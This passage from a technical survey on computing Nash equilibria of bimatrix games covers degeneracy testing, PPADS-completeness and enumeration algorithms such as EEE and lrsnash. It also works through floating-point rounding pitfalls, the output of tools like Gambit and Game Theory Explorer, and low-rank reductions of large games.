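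Biggar and colleagues apply the hardness of uniqueness to learning. They describe a rule that moves every strategy pair step by step to an equilibrium in any nondegenerate game. If there is only one equilibrium, each step points straight at it, but if there are several, the step from a randomly chosen pair almost never points at any of them. An efficient way to compute the steps would therefore give a test for uniqueness: compute the step from a random pair and check, in polynomial time, whether the line along it contains an equilibrium. Every problem in NP would then have an efficient randomised algorithm.

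An impossibility theorem from 2023 needs no such complexity assumption, but it relies on a degenerate 3 × 3 game. It also requires a measure of progress that decreases along every path and is constant on each component of equilibria.

### Testing for degeneracy

Campbell and Knight test for degeneracy by going through all pairs of supports. An m × n game has (2^m − 1)(2^n − 1) such pairs, which is more than a million for a 10 × 10 game. Du (2009) proved in *On the Complexity of Deciding Degeneracy in Games* that deciding whether a bimatrix game is degenerate is NP-complete, so a much faster method for all games is unlikely to exist.

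Du also starts from a formula, this time with n clauses of three literals each. Each of player 2's columns names a clause and one of the seven ways to assign truth values to its literals that make it true. Two columns conflict if they give some variable different values. Player 1 has three kinds of rows:

- for each column, a row that earns 1 against that column and 0 against the others;
- a row that always earns 1/n;
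- for each pair of conflicting columns, a row that earns slightly more than 1/2 against either of them and 0 against the others.

If an assignment makes the formula true, player 2 can mix equally over the n columns that agree with it. The n matching rows and the constant row then each give player 1 a payoff of 1/n. Every conflict row gives less, because the mixture includes at most one of its two columns. This mixture of n columns thus has n + 1 best responses, so the game is degenerate.

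The converse requires that the conflict rows create no other excess of best responses. Du therefore chooses their payoffs so that the amount above 1/2 triples from one row to the next. Suppose a conflict row is a best response with payoff u. No column can have probability above u, since its matching row would then have a payoff above u. The probabilities of the two conflicting columns must fall short of u by a small combined amount, which roughly triples from one row to the next. At least one of the two columns has half or more of this shortfall, which is too much for it to belong to an earlier conflict row that is also a best response. Each conflict row among the best responses can therefore be matched with a column of its own.

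An excess best response can then come only from the constant row, and only if player 2 uses exactly n columns with probability 1/n each. No two of these columns conflict, because otherwise their conflict row would earn more than 1/n. The columns therefore cover each clause once and give a consistent assignment that makes the formula true.

Nondegeneracy is easy to test when all payoffs are 0 or 1. Du states that such a game is nondegenerate if and only if each column of A and each row of B contains at most one 1. The condition should be exactly one 1, because all of player 1's rows tie against a column of zeros.

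### Finding an equilibrium of positive index

Kontogiannis and colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium of index +1 is PPADS-complete, assuming that the game is nondegenerate. In a PPADS problem, the task is to find where a path ends in a directed graph that a program describes node by node. Lemke–Howson paths, directed from index −1 to index +1, form such a graph, so the equilibrium problem is in PPADS.

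To show that it is as hard as any problem in PPADS, they turn an arbitrary graph of this kind into a game.

1. They draw the paths in a square. Wherever two paths cross, they reconnect the pieces so that the crossing disappears and no path gains or loses an end.
2. They construct a continuous map from the square to itself that has a fixed point at every end of a path except the given start. The fixed point has index +1 where a path arrives and −1 where one begins.
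3. They translate the map into a bimatrix game with one equilibrium for each fixed point. The sign of a determinant stays the same throughout, so each equilibrium has the index of its fixed point.
4. They change the payoffs slightly to make the game nondegenerate without changing the supports or indices of its equilibria.

Every equilibrium of index +1 then gives the last node of a path. If the graph has no isolated nodes, the equilibria correspond one to one to the endpoints of its paths, excluding the given start. Ghosh, Goldberg and Hollender had independently obtained such a correspondence earlier, without the indices. According to Kontogiannis and colleagues, theirs is the first PPADS-complete equilibrium problem whose input is a pair of payoff tables instead of a program describing a much larger object.

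Du's theorem makes it awkward to assume nondegeneracy, because no efficient test for it is known. Kontogiannis and colleagues therefore also consider a version of the problem for all bimatrix games, which also accepts any equilibrium that is not regular in Harsanyi's sense. This version is PPADS-complete too. It can be solved by perturbing the game, finding an equilibrium of index +1 in the perturbed game, and solving the original game's indifference equations for the same supports. The result is an exact equilibrium of the original game, and if it is regular, its index is +1.

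If the equilibrium that the procedure returns is not regular, it may lie on a component with any index. In the threat game, for example, the procedure may return (T, l). A small bonus for l makes this equilibrium strict, but the segment that contains it has index 0.

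## 2001–2026: Algorithms that list every component

Deciding whether a bimatrix game has more than one equilibrium is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every game. But for games with up to about 20 strategies per player, programs can usually list all extreme equilibria and assemble the components from them.

### From vertices to components

The full procedure has five steps.

1. Add a constant to each payoff table to make all payoffs positive, and list the vertices of P and Q with their labels.
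2. Keep every completely labelled pair of vertices except (0, 0). These pairs are the extreme equilibria.
3. Draw a graph with a node for each vertex that occurs in one of these pairs and an edge for each pair.
4. Split the graph into its connected parts. Each part gives one component.
5. In each part, find the maximal cliques (sets of vertices of P and Q with every possible edge between them). They give the maximal Nash subsets.

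The earlier zero-sum game with two identical rows shows how this works. Its payoffs are A = [[0, −1, 1], [−1, 0, 1], [−1, 0, 1]] and B = −A. After we add 2 to every payoff, the inequalities of P are

2x₁ + 3x₂ + 3x₃ ≤ 1, 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ ≤ 1, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1

for columns 1, 2 and 3. Those of Q are 2y₁ + y₂ + 3y₃ ≤ 1 for row 1 and y₁ + 2y₂ + 3y₃ ≤ 1 for both row 2 and row 3. With r1 to r3 as the row labels and c1 to c3 as the column labels, the nonzero vertices are these:

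| Polytope | Vertex | Mixed strategy | Labels | Missing labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1/3, 0, 0) | row 1 | r2, r3, c2 | r1, c1, c3 |
| P | (0, 1/3, 0) | row 2 | r1, r3, c1 | r2, c2, c3 |
| P | (0, 0, 1/3) | row 3 | r1, r2, c1 | r3, c2, c3 |
| P | (1/5, 1/5, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | r3, c1, c2 | r1, r2, c3 |
| P | (1/5, 0, 1/5) | (1/2, 0, 1/2) | r2, c1, c2 | r1, r3, c3 |
| Q | (1/2, 0, 0) | column 1 | r1, c2, c3 | r2, r3, c1 |
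| Q | (0, 1/2, 0) | column 2 | r2, r3, c1, c3 | r1, c2 |
| Q | (1/3, 1/3, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | r1, r2, r3, c3 | c1, c2 |
| Q | (0, 0, 1/3) | column 3 | r1, r2, r3, c1, c2 | c3 |

Only two of the 20 pairs are completely labelled. In both, player 2 plays (1/2, 1/2, 0), while player 1 plays (1/2, 1/2, 0) in one and (1/2, 0, 1/2) in the other. The graph therefore has two edges that share a node, and they form a single clique. The game's only component is the segment between these two equilibria.

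For the last step, Avis, Rosenberg and colleagues, in *Enumeration of Equilibria for Bimatrix Games*, adapt a backtracking algorithm that Bron and Kerbosch published in 1973. It lists about 2,000 cliques per second, whatever the size of the graph. This is normally fast enough, but a graph can have far more cliques than edges. If two players try to choose different numbers from 1 to 20, their game has 381 extreme equilibria and 1,048,575 maximal Nash subsets, which would take almost nine minutes to list at that speed. Finding the two components takes one pass through the 381 edges.

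### EEE: deciding label by label

Most vertices usually belong to no equilibrium, so listing them all wastes time. *Enumeration of All Extreme Equilibria of Bimatrix Games* (2001), by Audet, Hansen, Jaumard and Savard, presents an algorithm called EEE that avoids this.

EEE builds a search tree that splits into two branches for each pure strategy in turn. On one branch the strategy has probability zero, and on the other it is a best response. Either condition supplies the strategy's label and turns one inequality of P or Q into an equation. If the equations on a branch have no common solution, the program abandons that branch. After m + n choices, every label is present, so any remaining pair of points is an equilibrium.

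At each node, the program has a current pair of points, x and y, and branches on the strategy with the largest product of probability and payoff shortfall, the one furthest from satisfying either condition. It then solves a linear program to find a new point in whichever polytope the choice changed. Any objective would work, but Belhaiza (2010) explains in *The XGame Solver Software* that the original one was meant to guide the search towards equilibria. Avis and colleagues compared the original objective with others on random 17 × 17 games, which had 57 equilibria on average. The program took 186 seconds with the original objective, 397 seconds with none, and 146 seconds with one based on xᵀ(A + B)y − u − v, the expression Mangasarian used in 1964.

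In a nondegenerate game, each equilibrium appears at the end of only one branch, because exactly one of the two conditions holds for each strategy. An unplayed best response satisfies both, so the same equilibrium can appear more than once. In the duplicate-row game, 64 combinations of choices are possible, and three of them lead to equilibria. All three require row 1, column 1 and column 2 to be best responses and column 3 to have probability zero. They differ in the other two rows:

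| Row 2 | Row 3 | Player 1's remaining strategies |
|---|---|---|
| best response | probability zero | (1/2, 1/2, 0) |
| probability zero | best response | (1/2, 0, 1/2) |
| best response | best response | the whole segment |

In the last case, the linear program returns only one end of the segment. To find the other end, the original algorithm tries to set each positive variable to zero in turn. At (1/2, 1/2, 0), five variables are positive: x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂ and the payoff shortfall of column 3. Only x₂ can become zero, which gives (1/2, 0, 1/2), an equilibrium that another branch also finds. The algorithm must then delete the duplicates.

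Avis and colleagues reduced this extra work. In the duplicate-row game, once row 2 is a best response, the equation for row 3 is redundant and becomes a row of zeros in the program's system of equations. Their version deletes such rows and, after m + n choices, tries setting to zero only the variables associated with those rows. On a degenerate "dollar game" with 73 equilibria, this cut the running time from 14,806 seconds to 25 and the number of nodes from about 279 million to about 142,000.

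### lrsnash: one polytope and the matching faces

The program lrsnash lists all vertices of P but only the necessary vertices of Q. For each vertex x of P, it finds the labels that x lacks and the face of Q whose points have all those labels. If this face is not empty, each of its vertices forms an extreme equilibrium with x. In the duplicate-row game, the first three vertices of P in the table lead to empty faces, and the other two both lead to the vertex (1/3, 1/3, 0) of Q.

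The roles of P and Q can be exchanged. The vertex (1/3, 1/3, 0) of Q lacks the labels c1 and c2, and the points of P with both labels form an edge. The ends of this edge are the two extreme equilibrium strategies of player 1, so this one vertex of Q gives the whole segment.

To list the vertices, lrsnash uses David Avis's lexicographic reverse search. Suppose a linear function is largest at some starting vertex. With a fixed pivoting rule, the simplex algorithm follows a unique path from any other vertex to the starting one. These paths form a tree, which the program explores from the starting vertex by reversing the pivots, without having to store the vertices it has visited. Ties increase the work because the program moves between bases, and a vertex with extra labels can have many bases.

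Savani and von Stengel report that EEE, reimplemented with exact arithmetic, is faster than lrsnash on games of size 15 × 15 and larger. This is probably because lrsnash has to visit every vertex of one polytope, even if few belong to equilibria, while EEE can skip many at once.

### Integer programming and the cost of ties

Audet, Belhaiza and Hansen (2006), in *Enumeration of All the Extreme Equilibria in Game Theory*, express the same choices as an integer program. For each row i, a variable uᵢ equals 0 or 1 and satisfies

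xᵢ ≤ 1 − uᵢ and u − (Ay)ᵢ ≤ L · uᵢ,

where u without an index is player 1's best-response payoff and L is the difference between the largest and smallest payoffs in A. If uᵢ = 1, row i has probability zero. If uᵢ = 0, its payoff shortfall must be zero, so it is a best response. Player 2's columns have similar variables. Whenever the program finds an equilibrium, it searches for others with the same zeros and ones, and then adds a constraint that excludes this combination.

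They compared their method with the original EEE on random games, after deleting strictly dominated strategies. The density of a game is the share of its payoffs that are not zero. These are their averages over ten 10 × 10 games for each density:

| Density | Extreme equilibria | EEE (seconds) | Integer programming (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 0.54 | 3.18 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
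| 0.25 | 247 | 7,109 | 55.8 |
| 0.12 | 271.7 | 8,311 | 543 |

Games with many zeros have many ties. If each payoff is nonzero with probability 0.12, all ten of player 1's payoffs in a given column are zero with probability 0.88¹⁰, or about 28%, and then all his rows tie against that column. As the density of nonzero payoffs fell from 1 to 0.12, the number of extreme equilibria increased 26-fold and EEE's running time about 15,000-fold. Audet and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the number of nodes in the search tree, which grows as more strategies are weakly dominated.

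Integer programming was slower than EEE on dense games but much faster on sparse ones. The comparison did not include Avis and colleagues' improved treatment of ties, which might change the result for sparse games. The integer program also works for games with several players in which each player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from two-player games, but EEE does not extend directly to them.

### What Nashpy returns

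Nashpy's *Handle Degenerate games* shows that the Lemke–Howson algorithm fails on the duplicate-row game, where support enumeration finds only the two ends of the segment of equilibria.

Support enumeration goes through all pairs of supports and solves the indifference equations for each. For rows 1 and 2 and columns 1 and 2, each player has two unknown probabilities and two equations, and the solution is one end of the segment. Rows 1 and 3 give the other end in the same way. For all three rows and columns 1 and 2, player 1 has three unknown probabilities but still only two equations:

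x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1 and x₁ = x₂ + x₃.

Every equilibrium between the two ends solves these equations, so a solver that requires a unique solution returns nothing for this pair of supports, although Nashpy considers supports of different sizes by default.

Nashpy's vertex enumeration returns the same two equilibria. These are all the extreme equilibria, so only the graph step is missing. Support enumeration can miss even extreme equilibria. In the threat game, a search that accepts only unique solutions finds (T, l) and (B, r) but misses the segment's endpoint at which player 2 mixes equally, because the equations there do not determine her probabilities.

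The Lemke–Howson algorithm itself can solve the duplicate-row game, even without the lexicographic rule. If r1 is the missing label, x moves to (1/3, 0, 0) and picks up c2, so y₂ enters next. The slack variables of rows 2 and 3 are both 1 − 2y₂, which is a tie. If the slack of row 2 leaves, the equation for the other slack becomes

s(r3) = 0 + s(r2).

After another step in P, y₁ enters. Since y₁ does not appear in this equation, s(r3) does not fall, and a correct ratio test excludes the equation. The slack of row 1 leaves, and the algorithm stops with both players at (1/2, 1/2, 0). If the slack of row 3 leaves at the tie instead, the algorithm stops at the other end of the segment.

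If a program still computes the ratio for s(r3), it divides 0 by 0. In floating-point arithmetic the result is "nan" ("not a number"), which appears in Nashpy's output in place of player 2's strategy. This suggests that the failure comes from how the program handles the tie, not from the algorithm. The documentation excludes this example from its automatic tests, so newer versions may behave differently.

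### Rounding errors as payoff changes

Rounding can also hide a tie in the payoffs before pivoting begins. Computers usually store numbers in binary with about 16 significant digits, so 0.1 and 0.2 are stored slightly inexactly, and their computed sum exceeds the stored value of 0.3 by about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷. Suppose that player 2's payoff from T in the threat game is 0.3 instead of 3, and that a program reads it as 0.3 in one cell but computes it as 0.1 + 0.2 in the other. The error makes player 2's payoff slightly higher in the second cell, which replaces the segment with two isolated equilibria if that cell is (T, l) and removes the segment if it is (T, r).

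Rounding can also create a tie. If player 2 earned 3 at (T, l) and 3 + 10⁻²⁰ at (T, r), the only equilibrium would be (B, r). Standard floating-point numbers near 3 are about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so the program would store 3 in both cells and report a segment of equilibria that does not exist.

Many programs treat differences smaller than a set tolerance as zero. Nashpy's default tolerance for support enumeration is 10⁻¹⁶, and users can set it to 0. The default is larger than the rounding error in 0.1 + 0.2, but floating-point numbers near 100 are about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ apart, so a single rounding error there can far exceed it. A larger tolerance would treat more real differences as zero, so no single value is right for all games.

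Exact fractions avoid the problem, and they can represent every extreme equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs. But exact arithmetic cannot restore a tie that was lost when the payoffs were entered. Game Theory Explorer, Savani and von Stengel's software, accepts decimals and converts them to fractions. If a user types 0.333 in one cell and 1/3 in another, the program treats them as different payoffs.

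### Reading the output of current programs

Game Theory Explorer prints each extreme equilibrium on a line marked EE, with each player's numbered strategy and expected payoff (EP). It then lists the components as products of sets of these strategy numbers, as in its output for Bagwell's game.

Take the game with A = B = [[1, 1], [1, 0]], whose equilibria form two segments that meet at a corner. If T and L both have number 1, and row B and column R both have number 2, the component is

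{1} × {1, 2}
{1, 2} × {1}.

The first line is the segment where player 1 plays T, and the second is the segment where player 2 plays L. The two lines share a heading because the segments touch. Writing them as {1, 2} × {1, 2} would be wrong, because strategies from different lines cannot be combined freely. For the ring of equilibria in the game where players try to choose different numbers from 1 to 3, the program lists six products under one heading.

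The 2014 version does not print the index of a component. Savani and von Stengel planned to add it, using Balthasar's method.

Other programs provide parts of this output:

- Gambit is a long-established open-source collection of game-theory software. Its program for enumerating equilibria in two-player games uses exact fractions by default. According to Gambit's documentation, floating-point arithmetic is faster and gives acceptable results for "most games". In version 13, an option of Gambit also lists the convex sets that make up the equilibrium set. To obtain the components, one has to join the sets that have an extreme equilibrium in common.
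- lrsnash is part of Avis's library lrslib. The manual page by Avis and Lensberg (2020), in *LRSNASH(1)*, shows its output in fractions. Unlike Game Theory Explorer, it prints each player's strategy next to the other player's payoff. For one equilibrium of von Stengel's 3 × 2 game, for instance, player 2's strategy (1/3, 2/3) is followed by 4, which is what player 1 earns.
- Other software can call lrsnash. Gambit's *Using external programs to compute Nash equilibria* explains how, but users must install lrslib themselves. QuantEcon's *Computing Nash Equilibria* describes a function in the programming language Julia that uses lrsnash to list all extreme equilibria if the payoffs are integers or fractions.

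For games with more than two players, Gambit has a program that solves polynomial equations for each combination of supports. It fails when the equations are degenerate, and it can mark such supports as "singular". According to Gambit's documentation, these supports may contain equilibria, often a whole connected component.

### How large a game can be

McMullen's bound on the number of vertices shows why the practical limits are so sharp:

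| Size of the game | Largest possible number of vertices of P |
|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 341,088 |
| 20 × 20 | about 40 million |
| 25 × 25 | about 3.7 billion |
| 30 × 30 | about 460 billion |

Adding five strategies per player multiplies the bound by about 100, so a computer ten times as fast can handle only two or three more strategies per player. Typical games have fewer vertices than the bound, but the number still grows exponentially. In 2014, Savani and von Stengel considered enumeration practical for up to about 20 strategies per player and prohibitively slow above 25, or "certainly 30". Savani's older website, *Solve a Bimatrix Game*, accepts games of at most 15 × 15.

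The original version of EEE solved random games of up to 29 × 29 and 700 × 5. In the 700 × 5 case, Q has only five dimensions because player 2 has five columns, so even with 705 inequalities it has at most 492,102 vertices. The corresponding maximum in the 29 × 29 case is about 157 billion.

Deleting strictly dominated strategies makes a game smaller without losing equilibria. Audet and colleagues warn against deleting weakly dominated ones. In the threat game, deleting the weakly dominated column l would remove the whole segment of equilibria.

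The sequence form is a smaller representation of games that come from trees. In the earlier tree, with ten moves for player 1 and two replies to each, the table has 1,024 columns, but ten probabilities describe player 2's behaviour, one for her first reply to each move. The sequence form uses such probabilities instead of mixtures of complete strategies, and its size is proportional to that of the tree. Game Theory Explorer can use it to enumerate the equilibria of small trees. Ties at moves that play never reaches remain, although the sequence form removes redundant mixtures.

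One can still look for individual equilibria in games with hundreds of strategies. Game Theory Explorer does this with Lemke's 1965 method, which starts from an arbitrary pair of mixed strategies called the prior. Players at first respond only to the prior, then increasingly to each other's actual strategies as the prior's weight falls to zero. Different random priors often lead to different equilibria, but as with the Lemke–Howson algorithm, finding the same equilibrium every time does not prove that it is the only one.

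### Large games of low rank

A large payoff table may contain little independent information. *Computing all Nash equilibria of low-rank bi-matrix games* uses this to replace some large games by small ones. Suppose that

A = UĀVᵀ and B = UB̄Vᵀ,

where Ā and B̄ are small k × k tables. Player 1's expected payoff is then (Uᵀx)ᵀĀ(Vᵀy), and player 2's has the same form with B̄. Payoffs therefore depend only on the k numbers in Uᵀx and the k numbers in Vᵀy. In the reduced game, the players choose these numbers directly, from the polytopes of values that their mixed strategies can produce.

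The method obtains U and V from a singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, of A + tB, where t is any nonzero number. Let k be the rank of A + tB. The method works exactly when the columns of A and B together span a space of dimension k and their rows do too. If one value of t works, almost every value does, but sometimes no value works. For example, none works for A = [[0, 1], [0, 1]] and B = [[0, 1], [0, 0]], because the columns span two dimensions and the rows only one. This problem arises because the method requires the small tables to be square. If U and V can have different numbers of columns, A and B in this example reduce to size 2 × 1.

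Theobald uses low rank in another sense, enumerating the equilibria of games in which A + B has rank 1. A and B themselves may have full rank, and then the reduction does not make them smaller. Theobald instead varies a single parameter in a method similar to the simplex algorithm, and describes how to modify the method for degenerate games.

The reduction preserves the number of maximal Nash subsets and the payoffs on each, but not the number of extreme equilibria. In the duplicate-row game, Uᵀx depends only on x₁ and x₂ + x₃, so the identical rows become the same point. The segment of equilibria shrinks to a point, merging its two extreme equilibria. A random 8 × 9 game in the 2025 paper had 16 extreme equilibria before the reduction and 12 afterwards, with four maximal Nash subsets in both cases.

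The paper also tests the effect of expanding a small constrained game into an ordinary one. In one example, each player chooses a point from an octagon. Solving this game directly took about 0.1 seconds and found five extreme equilibria. Making each corner a pure strategy gives an 8 × 8 game with 148 extreme equilibria, which took about 20 seconds to find. The number grows because a point inside an octagon can be written as a mixture of its corners in many ways.

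In another example, A and B were 100 × 100 tables of rank 2, and the reduced game was 4 × 4. Its equilibrium payoffs formed three rectangles and a segment. The 100 × 100 game is easier than its size suggests, because deleting strictly dominated rows would already make it small. Player 1's payoff in each cell is m₁n₁ + m₂n₂, where m₁ and m₂ are integers from −2 to 2 that depend on the row, and n₁ and n₂ are integers from 1 to 4 that depend on the column. A row with m₁ = m₂ = 2 therefore strictly dominates every row with other values. On average, four of 100 random rows have these values, and player 1 is always indifferent between them.

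The largest test is more convincing because no single kind of row dominates the others. It used ten random 500 × 500 games in which both tables had rank at most 2 and the m and n values were integers from −3 to 3. The reduced games took about 10 seconds each on a desktop computer. They still contain many ties, because player 1's 500 rows can have at most 49 different lists of payoffs for him. Singular value decompositions usually involve irrational numbers, so computing them in floating-point arithmetic may not preserve these ties exactly. Using fractions for U and V, without requiring their columns to be perpendicular and of length 1, would keep the reduction exact.
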